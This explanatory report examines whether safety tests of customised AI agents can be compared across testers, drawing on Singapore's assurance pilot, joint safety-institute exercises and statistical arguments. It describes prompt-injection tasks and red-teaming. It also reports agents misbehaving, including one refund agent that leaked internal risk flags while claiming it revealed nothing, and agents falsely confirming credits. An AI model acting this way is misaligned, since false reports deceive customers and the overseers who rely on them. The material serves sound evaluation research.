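# Can safety tests of custom-configured AI agents be standardised and compared?

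## What is a custom AI agent, and who has to judge its safety?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as looking up a record, sending a message or moving money. It runs in a loop, whereas a chatbot returns text and stops. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, describes the loop: the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with the available tools, and the outcome goes back to the model, which plans the next step. Organisations rarely use an agent without changing it. They write their own instructions for it, connect it to their own records and set what it may do without asking anyone. The result is a custom agent, and two companies that start from the same model can end up with agents that have little in common.

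The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists harms that such agents can cause: erroneous, unauthorised or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. People outside the organisation, such as buyers, auditors, insurers and regulators, often have to judge how likely those harms are. They may face dozens of custom agents, each tested differently, with no obvious way to compare the results.

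### The elements of a configuration

A configuration is everything that makes up one deployed agent: the model version, instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, memory, guardrails (software that checks inputs and outputs and blocks some of them) and human approval steps. A deployment is one configuration in use by one organisation for a stated purpose. IMDA divides the agent slightly differently, into eight components that include planning, communication protocols and logging, but its list covers much the same things.

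Two invented deployments show how far the elements can pull one model apart.

| Element | Retailer's refund agent | Clinic's booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model M, version 1 | Model M, version 1 |
| Instructions | Apply the returns policy | Manage appointments; give no medical advice |
| Data sources | Orders, payments, returns policy | Patient records, clinicians' calendars |
| Tools | Look up an order, issue a refund, send an email | Check identity, read a record, change a booking |
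| Permissions | Refunds up to £50 | Read records after an identity check; write only to the calendar |
| Memory | Earlier conversations with the customer | Nothing once the call ends |
| Guardrails | Block a second refund on the same order | Block record details for unverified callers |
| Human approval | Finance staff approve refunds above £50 | A receptionist takes over if the caller mentions urgent symptoms |

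The retailer's likely losses are small, frequent and mostly recoverable. The clinic's are rarer and harder to undo, because nobody can take back a patient record once a stranger has heard it, and a wrong appointment can delay treatment. According to IMDA, a failure has more impact when an agent can access sensitive data, change records as well as read them, or take actions that are hard to reverse. IMDA also says that autonomy, complex tasks and exposure to outside content make failure more likely. Much of the clinic's risk comes from the agent reading records, even though read-only access is usually considered safer because the agent cannot damage the database.

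Both examples have real counterparts. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses a refund agent as a worked example in its guidance to businesses. Amazon sells Connect Health, an agent that connects to patient records, verifies callers and books appointments. According to the American Hospital Association's *Amazon Introduces Agentic AI for Health Care Providers* (2026), identity verification was generally available in March 2026, but appointment management was still in preview.

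A configuration can be written down quite exactly. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) describes a manifest, a list of an agent's software components with a cryptographic fingerprint of each one's content. If someone edits a line of the instructions, the fingerprint of the running agent no longer matches the declared one. But the deployment's safety also depends on whether the finance clerk who approves large refunds actually reads the requests, which a fingerprint of files can't capture.

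### Provider and deployer

The provider is the company that builds the model or the agent product, and the deployer is the organisation that configures and uses it. One agent may have several providers, such as a model developer, a platform and the makers of individual tools. A retailer that builds its own agent on a bought model is both provider and deployer.

The deployer bears most of the responsibility towards the public. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed it. Breaching consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The guidance also shows that an agent that never overpays refunds can still break the law by refusing refunds that the retailer owes. Customers have statutory rights when goods are faulty, and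 contracts may add longer return periods.

Being responsible for an agent's safety does not give a company all the information needed to judge it. The provider has the model's test results and knows when the model changes, while the deployer knows the refund limit, the returns policy and the customers. IMDA warns that deployers can find a third party's agent hard to observe or control, and advises them to demand disclosures and logs. An outside assessor may need evidence from both companies.

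### Why a safe model does not settle the matter

Providers test their models before release, but the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) says that assessing the model alone cannot establish whether a configured deployment is under appropriate control. It made this point in *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. AIUC publishes AIUC-1, a private standard for agents, and declares a commercial interest in the question, but the claim does not depend on its word.

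*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) contains a task in which a user asks an agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although no connected tool can issue one. If the agent wrote "I have added a credit to your account," the statement would be false, but it could be true if the same model had a working credit tool. A grader therefore has to know the configuration to judge the statement. In another of the benchmark's tasks, the deployer's own instructions are at fault. They forbid the agent to tell customers that a refund was denied and have it say that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there. Following instructions is normally good behaviour in a model, but here it misleads the customer.

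There is also evidence that the software around a model affects its measured safety. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through each of three kinds of surrounding software, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the three kinds barely changed the average safety score. The third, which splits a question into parts and hands them to separate model calls, lowered it by 7.3 percentage points. The effect varied by model. On questions that test whether a model flatters its user, splitting the work lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

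That conclusion seems right, but the study's evidence for it is less straightforward than it looks from the figures. Splitting the questions also removed their multiple-choice options, so part of the shift reflects a change in what the benchmark measured. The type of surrounding software explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The models were also tested on answering questions rather than on taking actions such as issuing refunds. A provider's results are therefore still informative, but they are a poor basis for predicting what one particular configuration will do.

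Results also vary with the kind of work. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, ran sixteen systems on 555 simulated business tasks at Salesforce, each with its own checks on what the agent did and what it left alone. Claude Opus 5 completed 88.4% of the retail tasks correctly and 65.6% of the customer-support tasks. Every system found support work harder, so the gap can't be attributed to configuration alone. Many of the failures were incomplete jobs rather than dangerous ones. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but met every requirement in only 66.8%.

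Results vary more in regulated work. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on customer-service tasks in six regulated fields. The models reached the right outcome in 69% of runs overall but only 13.6% of health care runs, and just 3 in 140 health care runs both reached the right outcome and followed the required procedure. A clinic that relied on the overall figure would have expected a success rate about five times too high.

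### The operating envelope

If safety belongs to a deployment, a safety claim needs to specify the conditions it covers. The operating envelope is the set of tasks, users, data, tools, actions and limits within which the deployer has approved the agent to run. The retailer's envelope might cover refunds of up to £50, on orders less than 30 days old, to verified account holders in Britain. The clinic's might cover routine appointments for registered adults who have passed the identity check.

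Researchers have begun to formalise the idea. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) writes the envelope as a tuple, an ordered list of mathematical objects:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Here Π is the set of actions the agent may perform, Σ the subject areas it may work in, Φ the safety properties that must hold in every run, and Γ the regulatory rules on its decisions. In the retailer's case, "issue a refund of up to £50" belongs in Π and "never refund an order twice" in Φ. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses four limits: the agent's level of autonomy, the conditions it works in, the types of action it takes and the controls around it. The aim is to turn "is this agent reliable?" into a statement that a test could prove wrong.

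An agent's configuration may not match its envelope. Suppose the retailer writes the £50 limit into the instructions, but the payment tool accepts any amount. The agent can then make payments above the approved limit, and only the instructions tell it not to. IMDA cautions that agents can bypass or "forget" limits of that kind. A tester who knows the envelope would know to test this limit by asking for £51.

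### Four judges and their decisions

A business buyer decides whether to buy an agent or a service that relies on one, usually choosing from several candidates. An auditor decides whether the evidence meets stated criteria and, in some schemes, whether to certify. An insurer decides whether to cover the deployment and at what price. A regulator decides what to permit, which can mean approval in advance or, as in the CMA's guidance, enforcement after a breach.

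These decisions call for different measurements. Suppose refund agent A wrongly pays 2 requests in 100, and a tight limit keeps the average loss to £10. Agent B errs once in 1,000 requests, but it has no limit and loses £1,000 each time. Over 100,000 requests the expected losses are:

A: 100,000 × 0.02 × £10 = £20,000

B: 100,000 × 0.001 × £1,000 = £100,000

A buyer who ranks the agents by error rate picks B. An auditor with a pass mark of 1% passes B and fails A. An insurer expects to pay five times as much for B as for A. The regulator may want to know how many customers were legally owed a refund but didn't get one, which these figures don't show.

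An insurer would also need facts that test scores leave out, including how many requests of each kind the agent receives (the deployment's operational profile). AIUC suggests that financial institutions and authorities monitor the maximum value and speed of an agent's transactions, the sensitivity of the records it can reach, and the time staff need to detect and reverse an error. AIUC proposed these measures for tracking risk across the financial system, but they are close to what an insurer needs to set a price.

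ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, reserves "third party" for a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. It classes purchasers, and regulators who protect consumers, as second parties. People commonly use the term more loosely and call all four judges third parties because none of them built the agent.

### Testing, assurance, certification and accreditation

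Four words for what such judges do, or rely on, are easy to confuse.

Testing means following a procedure to determine some characteristic of a thing. For example, a tester might send the refund agent 200 requests for more than £50 and count how many it pays without approval. Somebody still has to decide whether that number is good enough.

Assurance is a judgement about a specific system and use, based on evidence and made by someone independent of the builder. For example, a clinic's internal audit team might study the test results, access logs and identity check, and conclude that the agent is fit to handle routine telephone bookings but not calls from relatives. AIUC accepts internal reviewers if they are separate from development and daily operation. It adds that assurance does not guarantee safety and that the deployer remains accountable.

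Certification is a third party's statement that a product or organisation meets stated criteria. If an outside body's scheme requires only that the refund agent log every payment and enforce its limit, the agent can be certified even if it wrongly refuses claims for faulty goods. The clinic's audit team could not issue a certificate, because ISO/IEC classes its work as a first-party activity.

Accreditation is an authority's recognition that a tester or certifier is competent. A national accreditation body might review the methods and staff of the laboratory that tested the clinic's agent and accredit the laboratory for that type of test, without having to examine the agent itself.

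## How are deployments tested today, and would two testers reach the same result?

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot shows how outside firms test AI applications in practice. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began the pilot in February 2025. It paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 organisations came from Singapore and the rest from eight other countries and territories. The deployers included banks, a hospital and an airport. The foundation described the work in *Testing Real-World Generative AI Systems* (2025).

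Every application in the pilot had to use at least one large language model or multimodal model and be live or due to go live. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or ran the application, and had to test the whole application rather than the underlying model. Only three of the 17 applications used a model to direct an agent's workflow. Most summarised documents or answered questions using a company's own files, and 12 kept a human in the loop. The pilot is therefore better evidence about custom AI applications in general than about agents that move money or change records.

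IMDA and the Foundation wanted to learn how testers choose and run their tests. They did not ask for the results, which stayed with the deployers and testing firms, so nobody can use the pilot to tell which application was safer or whether any was safe enough.

### Risks, test data and judges in the pilot

Each deployer first named the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers then covered some of those in the time available. Inaccuracy is the most common risk in the report's chart, with 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of sector rules or internal compliance requirements follow with nine each. Security and inappropriate disclosure of data have three each, but would probably rank higher among agents like the refund agent and the clinic's booking agent.

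The testers got their data from four sources:

- **Benchmarks**: published sets of tasks with fixed answers or marking criteria (five applications).
- **Red-teaming**: deliberate attempts to make the application misbehave (seven).
- **Application-specific data**: cases taken from the deployer's records or written to resemble them (nine).
- **Simulation**: invented situations that are unusual but plausible (ten).

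Those counts come from the report's chart. They don't match its text, which lists application-specific data as the most common source. The report is consistent, however, in showing that testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check content safety in public-facing applications. One other use was at the technology company NCS, where the testing firm Parasoft checked AI-rewritten code against standard security rules. A published benchmark can't show whether a chatbot answers correctly from one company's internal manual, so testers had to find or make their own test material. They had difficulty doing so in 13 of the 17 cases.

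A judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or a language model, then decides whether each response was acceptable. The report's table lists people as judges in 14 of the 17 cases, language models in 13 and fixed rules in 9, but its text gives 13, 14 and 10. On either count, at least 10 cases used both people and language models, and many used people to check the models' verdicts.

The metrics had little in common, and a score on one cannot be converted into a score on another. Fairly AI tested a tool from MIND Interview that screens job candidates, and calculated impact ratios, which divide the rate at which the tool favours one sex or race by the rate for the most favoured group. AIDX graded on a point scale how well a health assistant from Synapxe, a Singaporean health technology agency, blocked requests outside its policy. To find the share of correct facts, Softserve compared the facts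 that an application at Changi General Hospital had extracted from medical reports with a version that a human expert had checked. The pilot report warns that a standard summary score may weight every fact equally, even though a wrong polyp count in a colonoscopy report can make the whole summary useless.

PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI both tested Changi Airport's chatbot, but they measured different things, so comparing their findings would not show whether two testers reach the same result. PRISM Eval attacked the chatbot in six areas of content safety, while Guardrails AI simulated large numbers of users to look for invented answers, toxic content and refusals of legitimate questions.

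The number of tests also varied. Most testers ran a few hundred cases, but two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. If an application fails once in 1,000 requests on average, a tester who runs 300 cases has a 74% chance of seeing no failures (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), while one who runs 100,000 is almost certain to see some. Two identical applications could therefore receive accurate reports that make the one tested less look safer.

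Repeatability was a problem in three cases, because an application can respond differently to the same input. When asked what should come next, participants called for standards under which "same system, two testers = same outcome".

### The Sandbox and its first agents

IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* (Siew, 2025) reports that they added agents, data leakage and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the AI reads) to its scope. An engagement lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

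The AI Verify Foundation (2026) announced that by May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors. The announcement listed 13 new pairs of deployers and testers, so the total seems to include the pilot's 17. The programme's home page still gave the total as 30 at the start of December 2026.

At least two of the 13 new cases involve agents: Savos, a hiring product, and an accounting application from Earlybird AI. A third, from City Developments, is harder to classify. The AI Verify Foundation's May announcement describes the application as an internal chatbot for managers, but its *Making AI Assurance Work in the Real World* describes the same pair's work as an evaluation of AI agents for real estate.

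The Savos case shows how much detail the Sandbox makes public. Savos, from impress.ai, has a feature that interviews job applicants by chat and chooses the follow-up questions without a human in the loop. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally*, the testing firm Asenion, which Fairly AI had become part of, sent the interviewer adversarial prompts. A language model marked each response as a pass, a fail or inconclusive, and human reviewers could overrule it. In each risk category, Asenion stopped at the first successful attack and treated the risk as high. If no attack succeeded, it kept testing until it was 95% confident that the failure rate was no more than 1%. With independent tests, that takes 299 passes in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

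This rule is sensible for deciding whether to release a product, but it produces poor data for comparing products. An interviewer that first fails on the second attack and one that first fails on the 290th both get a fail, with no failure rate. For bias, Asenion used impact ratios by race and gender, much as Fairly AI had done for MIND Interview. The two hiring tools should therefore be easier to compare than most pairs in the programme, but neither the pilot report nor the Savos case study gives the ratios.

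The rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) require the deployer and the tester to keep results confidential. Participants publish limited details "(not actual test results)", including the methods, the metrics and the thresholds for a good result. A buyer can therefore use a case study to learn how to commission a test, but not to choose between products. Testers do not have to follow the Starter Kit, IMDA's voluntary testing guidance.

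Fourtitude, which makes customer-service chatbots, took part in both phases, with a different tester each time. AIDX tested a Fourtitude chatbot in the pilot and found the share of successful attacks hard to interpret without a baseline, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025). Dynamo AI tested a Fourtitude chatbot in the Sandbox, and its list of risks included religious, racial, political and royal sensitivities, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* (2025). Repeat tests like these could show whether testing firms agree if the firms ran the same tests on the same version of a chatbot and published the scores.

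### The safety institutes' joint exercise

Government testers have published more. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced AI) and similar government offices. In July 2025 it published a joint testing exercise on agents, in which the United States did not take part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counted this as the network's third joint exercise and found no later one.

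*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of work. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes took tasks mainly from public benchmarks and translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, giving 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others made a harmless request, but a file or website the agent would use contained a malicious instruction. A third group was ambiguous, such as a request to send information to someone who shares a name with another person. All the tools were simulated.

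Two models acted as agents. Model A, the larger, passed about 33% to 57% of tasks depending on the language, with a mean of about 46%. Model B, the smaller, passed 14% to 35%, with a mean of about 23%.

Those ranges don't support a ranking of languages, because each figure comes from a single run and translation errors sometimes broke the tools. The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. On the ambiguous tasks, an agent that could not operate its tools failed even if it did no harm. The Canadian team saw the opposite effect in Farsi, where agents often began a harmful task but could not finish it. The team suspected that the models resisted some injected instructions in Farsi only because they were less able to follow them, and expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

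In the same exercise, human annotators and two language models judged the same runs. The stronger model disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one on 23% to 41%. In some runs, an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. Humans failed the agent for going along with the request, while some model judges passed it because the harm was incomplete. The models were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin Chinese both models were stricter.

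Disagreement on that scale could change a verdict. If a judge differs from humans on 25% of tasks, its pass rate can be as much as 25 percentage points above or below theirs. Often the errors partly cancel out, but a reader who has only the pass rate can't tell whether they did.

Singapore ran the main tests for every language, while the other institutes translated tasks and marked results. This strand therefore provides evidence about judges, but not about whether two institutes, each using its own software, would get the same scores.

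### Settings, attempts and broken tests

The second strand was about the harness, the software that presents tasks to the agent, provides or simulates tools, and records what the agent does. The UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two other models, E and F, on hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. They used 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. They normally ran each task ten times and changed one setting at a time. These tasks test ability rather than safety, but safety testers also have to specify these settings.

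| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench |
| Agent's instructions | Adding reasoning instructions took Model E from 67.5% to 62.0% on Intercode |
| Tools | Without the Python tool, models used 13 to 120 times as many tokens on Intercode; success fell slightly |
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings |
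| Limit on tokens (units of text processed) | Doubling it from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes |

In the institutes' statistical model, neither the instructions nor the removal of single tools had a significant effect. The benchmark had the largest effect, as it had in Gringras's study of the software around models. The report is inconsistent about temperature. Its detailed analysis shows that temperature affected Model E and left Model F largely unaffected, but its summary of key findings reverses the two models. The detailed analysis is backed by the data and is probably right. In a separate experiment in the fraud and leakage strand, South Korea's institute found no significant effect of temperature on Model A. A tester can't assume that a setting won't affect one model just because it didn't affect another.

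Results also varied when the same test was repeated. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and for Model F the number was 45. Two testers who each ran every task once might get similar averages but would find quite different failures. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The number of attempts can also affect whether a test finds a dangerous behaviour. Suppose the retailer's refund agent wrongly pays a £51 request 5% of the time. A tester who tries the request once has a 5% chance of catching the fault, and one who tries it ten times has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). One tester could therefore report a pass and the other a fail without either making an error.

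Some failures came from the tests themselves. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The faults may not have caused those failures, since agents could often work around them. But a tester who repaired the environment first might well report higher scores for the same agents.

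### Two institutes test the same agents

In 2026 the Singapore and South Korean institutes ran something close to the experiment that the pilot's participants had asked for. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that each institute built its own harness and tested the same three agent models on the same 12 scenarios. Each institute had designed six of the scenarios, which included onboarding new staff, booking a flight and handling a refund. Both institutes used the same marking criteria and the same language model as judge, and ran every scenario ten times with every agent.

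The harnesses differed in ways that might look minor. In Singapore's, the agent talked directly to a simulated user, while in South Korea's it had to call a tool to ask the user a question. Singapore used imitation or locally installed tools, and South Korea connected some agents to live services. The two institutes also set different limits on run length.

A run was fully correct if the agent did everything the task required, and fully safe if it did not mishandle any data the criteria covered.

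| Scenarios | Agent model | Fully correct, Singapore's harness | Fully correct, South Korea's harness | Fully safe, Singapore's harness | Fully safe, South Korea's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Singapore's | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Singapore's | C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| South Korea's | A | 71.4% | 70.0% | 46.4% | 40.0% |
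| South Korea's | B | 74.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| South Korea's | C | 65.4% | 50.0% | 36.5% | 38.0% |

On Singapore's scenarios, Model B was correct more often than the other two models in one harness and less often than both in the other. With 60 runs on each side, chance would produce a 23-point gap only about once in a hundred times. Most of the other gaps could be noise. The institutes changed several things between the harnesses at once, so the experiment can't show which one was responsible.

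The two institutes' results agreed more closely on safety. Model B was fully safe most often in both harnesses and on both sets of scenarios. The institutes also counted runs that were both fully correct and fully safe. On that measure, the three models ranked in the same order in both harnesses, although A and C were sometimes too close to separate. But on Singapore's scenarios, Model B scored 58.3% in Singapore's harness and 35.0% in South Korea's. A buyer choosing between the three models would have picked B from either report, but an auditor with a pass mark of 50% would have passed B on Singapore's figures and failed it on South Korea's.

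Even the safety scores depend on how much of the task the agent completes. If an agent never sends an email, nobody can check whether the email would have leaked a password, so the judge marks that criterion as not applicable. For Model C on South Korea's scenarios, the judge did this for 2.5% of the safety criteria in Singapore's harness and 19.1% in South Korea's. Baek and colleagues left those criteria out of the safety scores and reported their share separately. Without that share, an agent that often fails early in a task can look careful.

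The model judge was much less of a problem than in the joint exercise. When people checked a sample of runs, they agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in South Korea's. Agreement on whole runs, which is closer to what the joint exercise measured, was 91.7% in Singapore's sample. The institutes had written 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task and kept them factual where they could. For example, the judge had to decide whether an email contained an API key (a password for software), not whether it contained "sensitive information". These criteria probably explain much of the improvement, but perhaps not all of it, because the tasks and models were different too.

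Whether two testers agree also depends on what the judge sees. In one refund run, the agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags. It then sent the customer a message listing them and reported that it had revealed nothing. A judge who read only the final report would have passed the agent. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) guards against such misses by adding rules that check for concrete unsafe effects, and it counts the runs that a model judge calls safe but in which the rules detect harm.

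Some evidence suggests that the choice of model judge matters less when the criteria are explicit. *SafePro* (2026), a benchmark of harmful professional tasks, used three models from different companies to judge the same agents, giving each judge written criteria for safe and unsafe behaviour. The three judges compared the agents consistently, and none favoured itself. This supports using such judges to rank agents, but it doesn't establish that the rates of unsafe behaviour they find match those a human would find, which an insurer would need to estimate losses.

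## When can results from different tests be compared?

Suppose one tester reports that an agent failed 2% of its tests, and another reports 3% for a different agent. Those figures describe past trials, but a buyer wants to know which agent will fail more often, or cost more, in their own business. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for drawing such conclusions from scores. They write mainly about attack tests but extend the argument to other evaluations of generative AI.

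One condition is that the scores estimate comparable quantities. A medical study that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard drug would not show which was better, however many patients took part. Safety test scores have the same problem when two testers count different things as failures or allow different numbers of attempts.

Each score must also measure its quantity accurately. Using the same judge for both agents doesn't guarantee this. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both misbehave half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. But it undercounts misbehaviour in one system and overcounts it in the other, so their scores are 46% and 60%. Judge errors distort scores more when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails in 0.5% of runs, and a judge catches 90% of those failures but also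 flags 2% of the good runs. The judge will report a failure rate of about 2.4%, and most of the reported failures will be false alarms.

### Failure rate, expected loss, conformity and level

Testers report at least four kinds of result, each with its own requirements for comparison.

| Kind of result | Example for a refund agent | What two results need in common |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Wrongly pays 2 requests in 100 | The definition of a failure and the mix of tasks |
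| Expected loss | Loses £200 per 1,000 requests | The definition, the mix and a way to value harm |
| Conformity | Meets the rule "no refund above £50 without approval" | The requirement and the strength of the evidence |
| Ordinal level | Rated level 3 out of 5 | The scale and the boundaries between its levels |

Expected loss is the failure rate multiplied by severity, the average loss per failure. It can rank agents in the opposite order to the failure rate, as it did for the two refund agents with different payment limits.

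Ordinal levels, like hotel stars, show rank but not how far apart the ranks are. Level 4 is better than level 2 but not twice as good, and the gap between levels 2 and 3 may be much larger than that between 3 and 4. Averaging levels across several risks therefore produces a number with no clear meaning. Two five-level schemes may also draw the boundaries between levels in different places.

Readers can use a reported failure rate to check whether an agent meets a 1% limit, but they can't work out the rate from a pass. Passing also depends partly on luck. Asenion's rule for the Savos interviewer required 299 successes in a row. If the trials were independent, an agent that failed 0.3% of the time, well inside the 1% limit, would pass only 41% of the time.

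### Tests with different mixes of tasks

Software reliability engineers have long accounted for the fact that failure rates depend on how software is used. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. It contrasts this with accuracy, the share of correct answers on one fixed dataset. The operational profile, which is the real mix of tasks in a deployment, links the two.

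*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies a measure from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The measure is the probability of dangerous failure on demand, where a demand is one occasion when the system has to do its job. The paper concludes that an assessment must specify both the intended use and what counts as a failure, because users differ on both.

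If a deployment handles K kinds of task, its overall failure rate F is:

F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + p_K f_K

Here p is the share of tasks of each kind, which depends on the deployment, and f is the agent's failure rate on that kind.

How two agents compare can depend on the shares of routine tasks and refunds that testers choose. In a new hypothetical example, agent A fails 0.1% of routine tasks and 4% of refunds, while agent B fails 0.5% of routine tasks and 2% of refunds.

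| Agent | Routine tasks | Refunds | Mix with 5% refunds | Mix with one-sixth refunds | Mix with half refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 4% | **0.295%** | 0.75% | 2.05% |
| B | 0.5% | 2% | 0.575% | 0.75% | **1.25%** |

A's tester uses the mix with 5% refunds and reports a failure rate of 0.295%. B's tester uses equal numbers of refunds and routine tasks and reports 1.25%. Both reports are correct, but B would be safer for a retailer whose requests were half refunds, because A would fail 2.05% of the time on that mix. Comparing the two reported rates would instead suggest that A is about four times safer.

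The ranking changes where the two agents' overall rates are equal. If r is the share of refunds, then in percentage points:

0.1 + 3.9r = 0.5 + 1.5r, so r = 0.4 ÷ 2.4 = 1/6

Agent A is safer when refunds make up less than one in six tasks, and agent B is safer when they make up more. If refunds were 10% of a shop's tasks for most of the year and 30% in January, A would be safer for most of the year and B would be safer in January.

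The crossing point can change when some failures are more severe than others. If a failed refund costs £40 and a failed routine task £1, B's failures cost less than A's even on the mix where A looked better. Over 1,000 tasks, 5% of them refunds, A loses about £81 and B about £45.

Testers can avoid much of the problem by publishing a failure rate for each kind of task, so that readers can weight the rates by their own share of each kind. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes how to do this. The assessor groups tasks of similar difficulty, estimates each group's share from a usage log, and combines the shares with the failure rates. Because a short log is weak evidence of future use, the method gives a range for each share. In the standard version of the model it uses, m refunds among M logged requests give a share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight of the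 assessor's prior uncertainty. With 5 refunds in 30 requests and s set to 2, the range is 16% to 22%. That range includes one in six, so readers can't tell from the log whether A or B is safer, even before allowing for chance variation in the log.

The failure rates are uncertain too. A test of 1,000 tasks with 5% refunds contains only 50 refunds. If A fails two of them, its estimated failure rate on refunds is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. That is too imprecise to predict how A would perform at a shop where half the requests are refunds. A tester who expects readers to have a different mix of tasks needs to include more of the rare kinds than would normally occur, and report results for each kind separately.

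### What a test without failures can show

A report of "no failures in 5,000 trials" sounds like very strong evidence. If the trials are independent, the calculation behind Asenion's 299 passes also gives a 95% upper limit on the agent's true failure rate, f. The limit is the value of f at which the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5%:

(1 − f)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/5,000 = 0.06%

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the shortcut works for any large number of trials. To support a claim of "less than one failure in 10,000", a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure.

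The weakest assumption in comparing results is that trials are independent. Testers often write a limited number of templates and produce many variants of each by changing names, amounts and wording. If an agent correctly handles one request for a £51 refund, it will probably handle the same request from a customer with another name, so the second trial adds little information.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a standard correction for grouped questions into language model testing. The correction counts a group of questions as one observation if their answers always agree, and counts every question in full if the answers are unrelated. Miller recalculated the standard errors (a measure of how far a score might be from its true value) for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The corrected standard errors were about three times the uncorrected ones on a reading test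 with several questions about each passage, 1.9 times on a mathematics test that repeats its questions in several languages, and 1.1 times on another reading test.

For groups of equal size, a common approximation turns the number of trials into an effective number. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, uses the same formula for repeated answers to a single question. With n trials, m variants of each template and a correlation of ρ between variants:

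effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 5,000 trials consist of 100 templates with 50 variants each, and assume a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same template. The effective number of trials is then 5,000 ÷ 25.5, or about 196. With no failures observed, the upper limit on the failure rate rises about 25-fold, from 0.06% to about 1.5%.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption that can't be checked with a test that had no failures, because checking it requires seeing how failures are grouped. Miller's ratios imply correlations of very roughly 0.1 to 0.5 if the groups were of equal size, although they concern wrong answers, not rare safety failures. The formula is designed for averages, so it is only a rough guide when there are no failures. The beta-binomial, a common statistical model of grouped failures, gives a limit of about 0.7% for a correlation of 0.5. With complete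 correlation, the limit is 3%.

More variants would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 templates can never be worth more than 200 independent trials, however many variants each has. With only ten variants per template, the tester would run 1,000 trials instead of 5,000, and these would still be worth 182 independent trials. The money would be better spent on new templates. A report should therefore give the number of templates as well as the number of trials.

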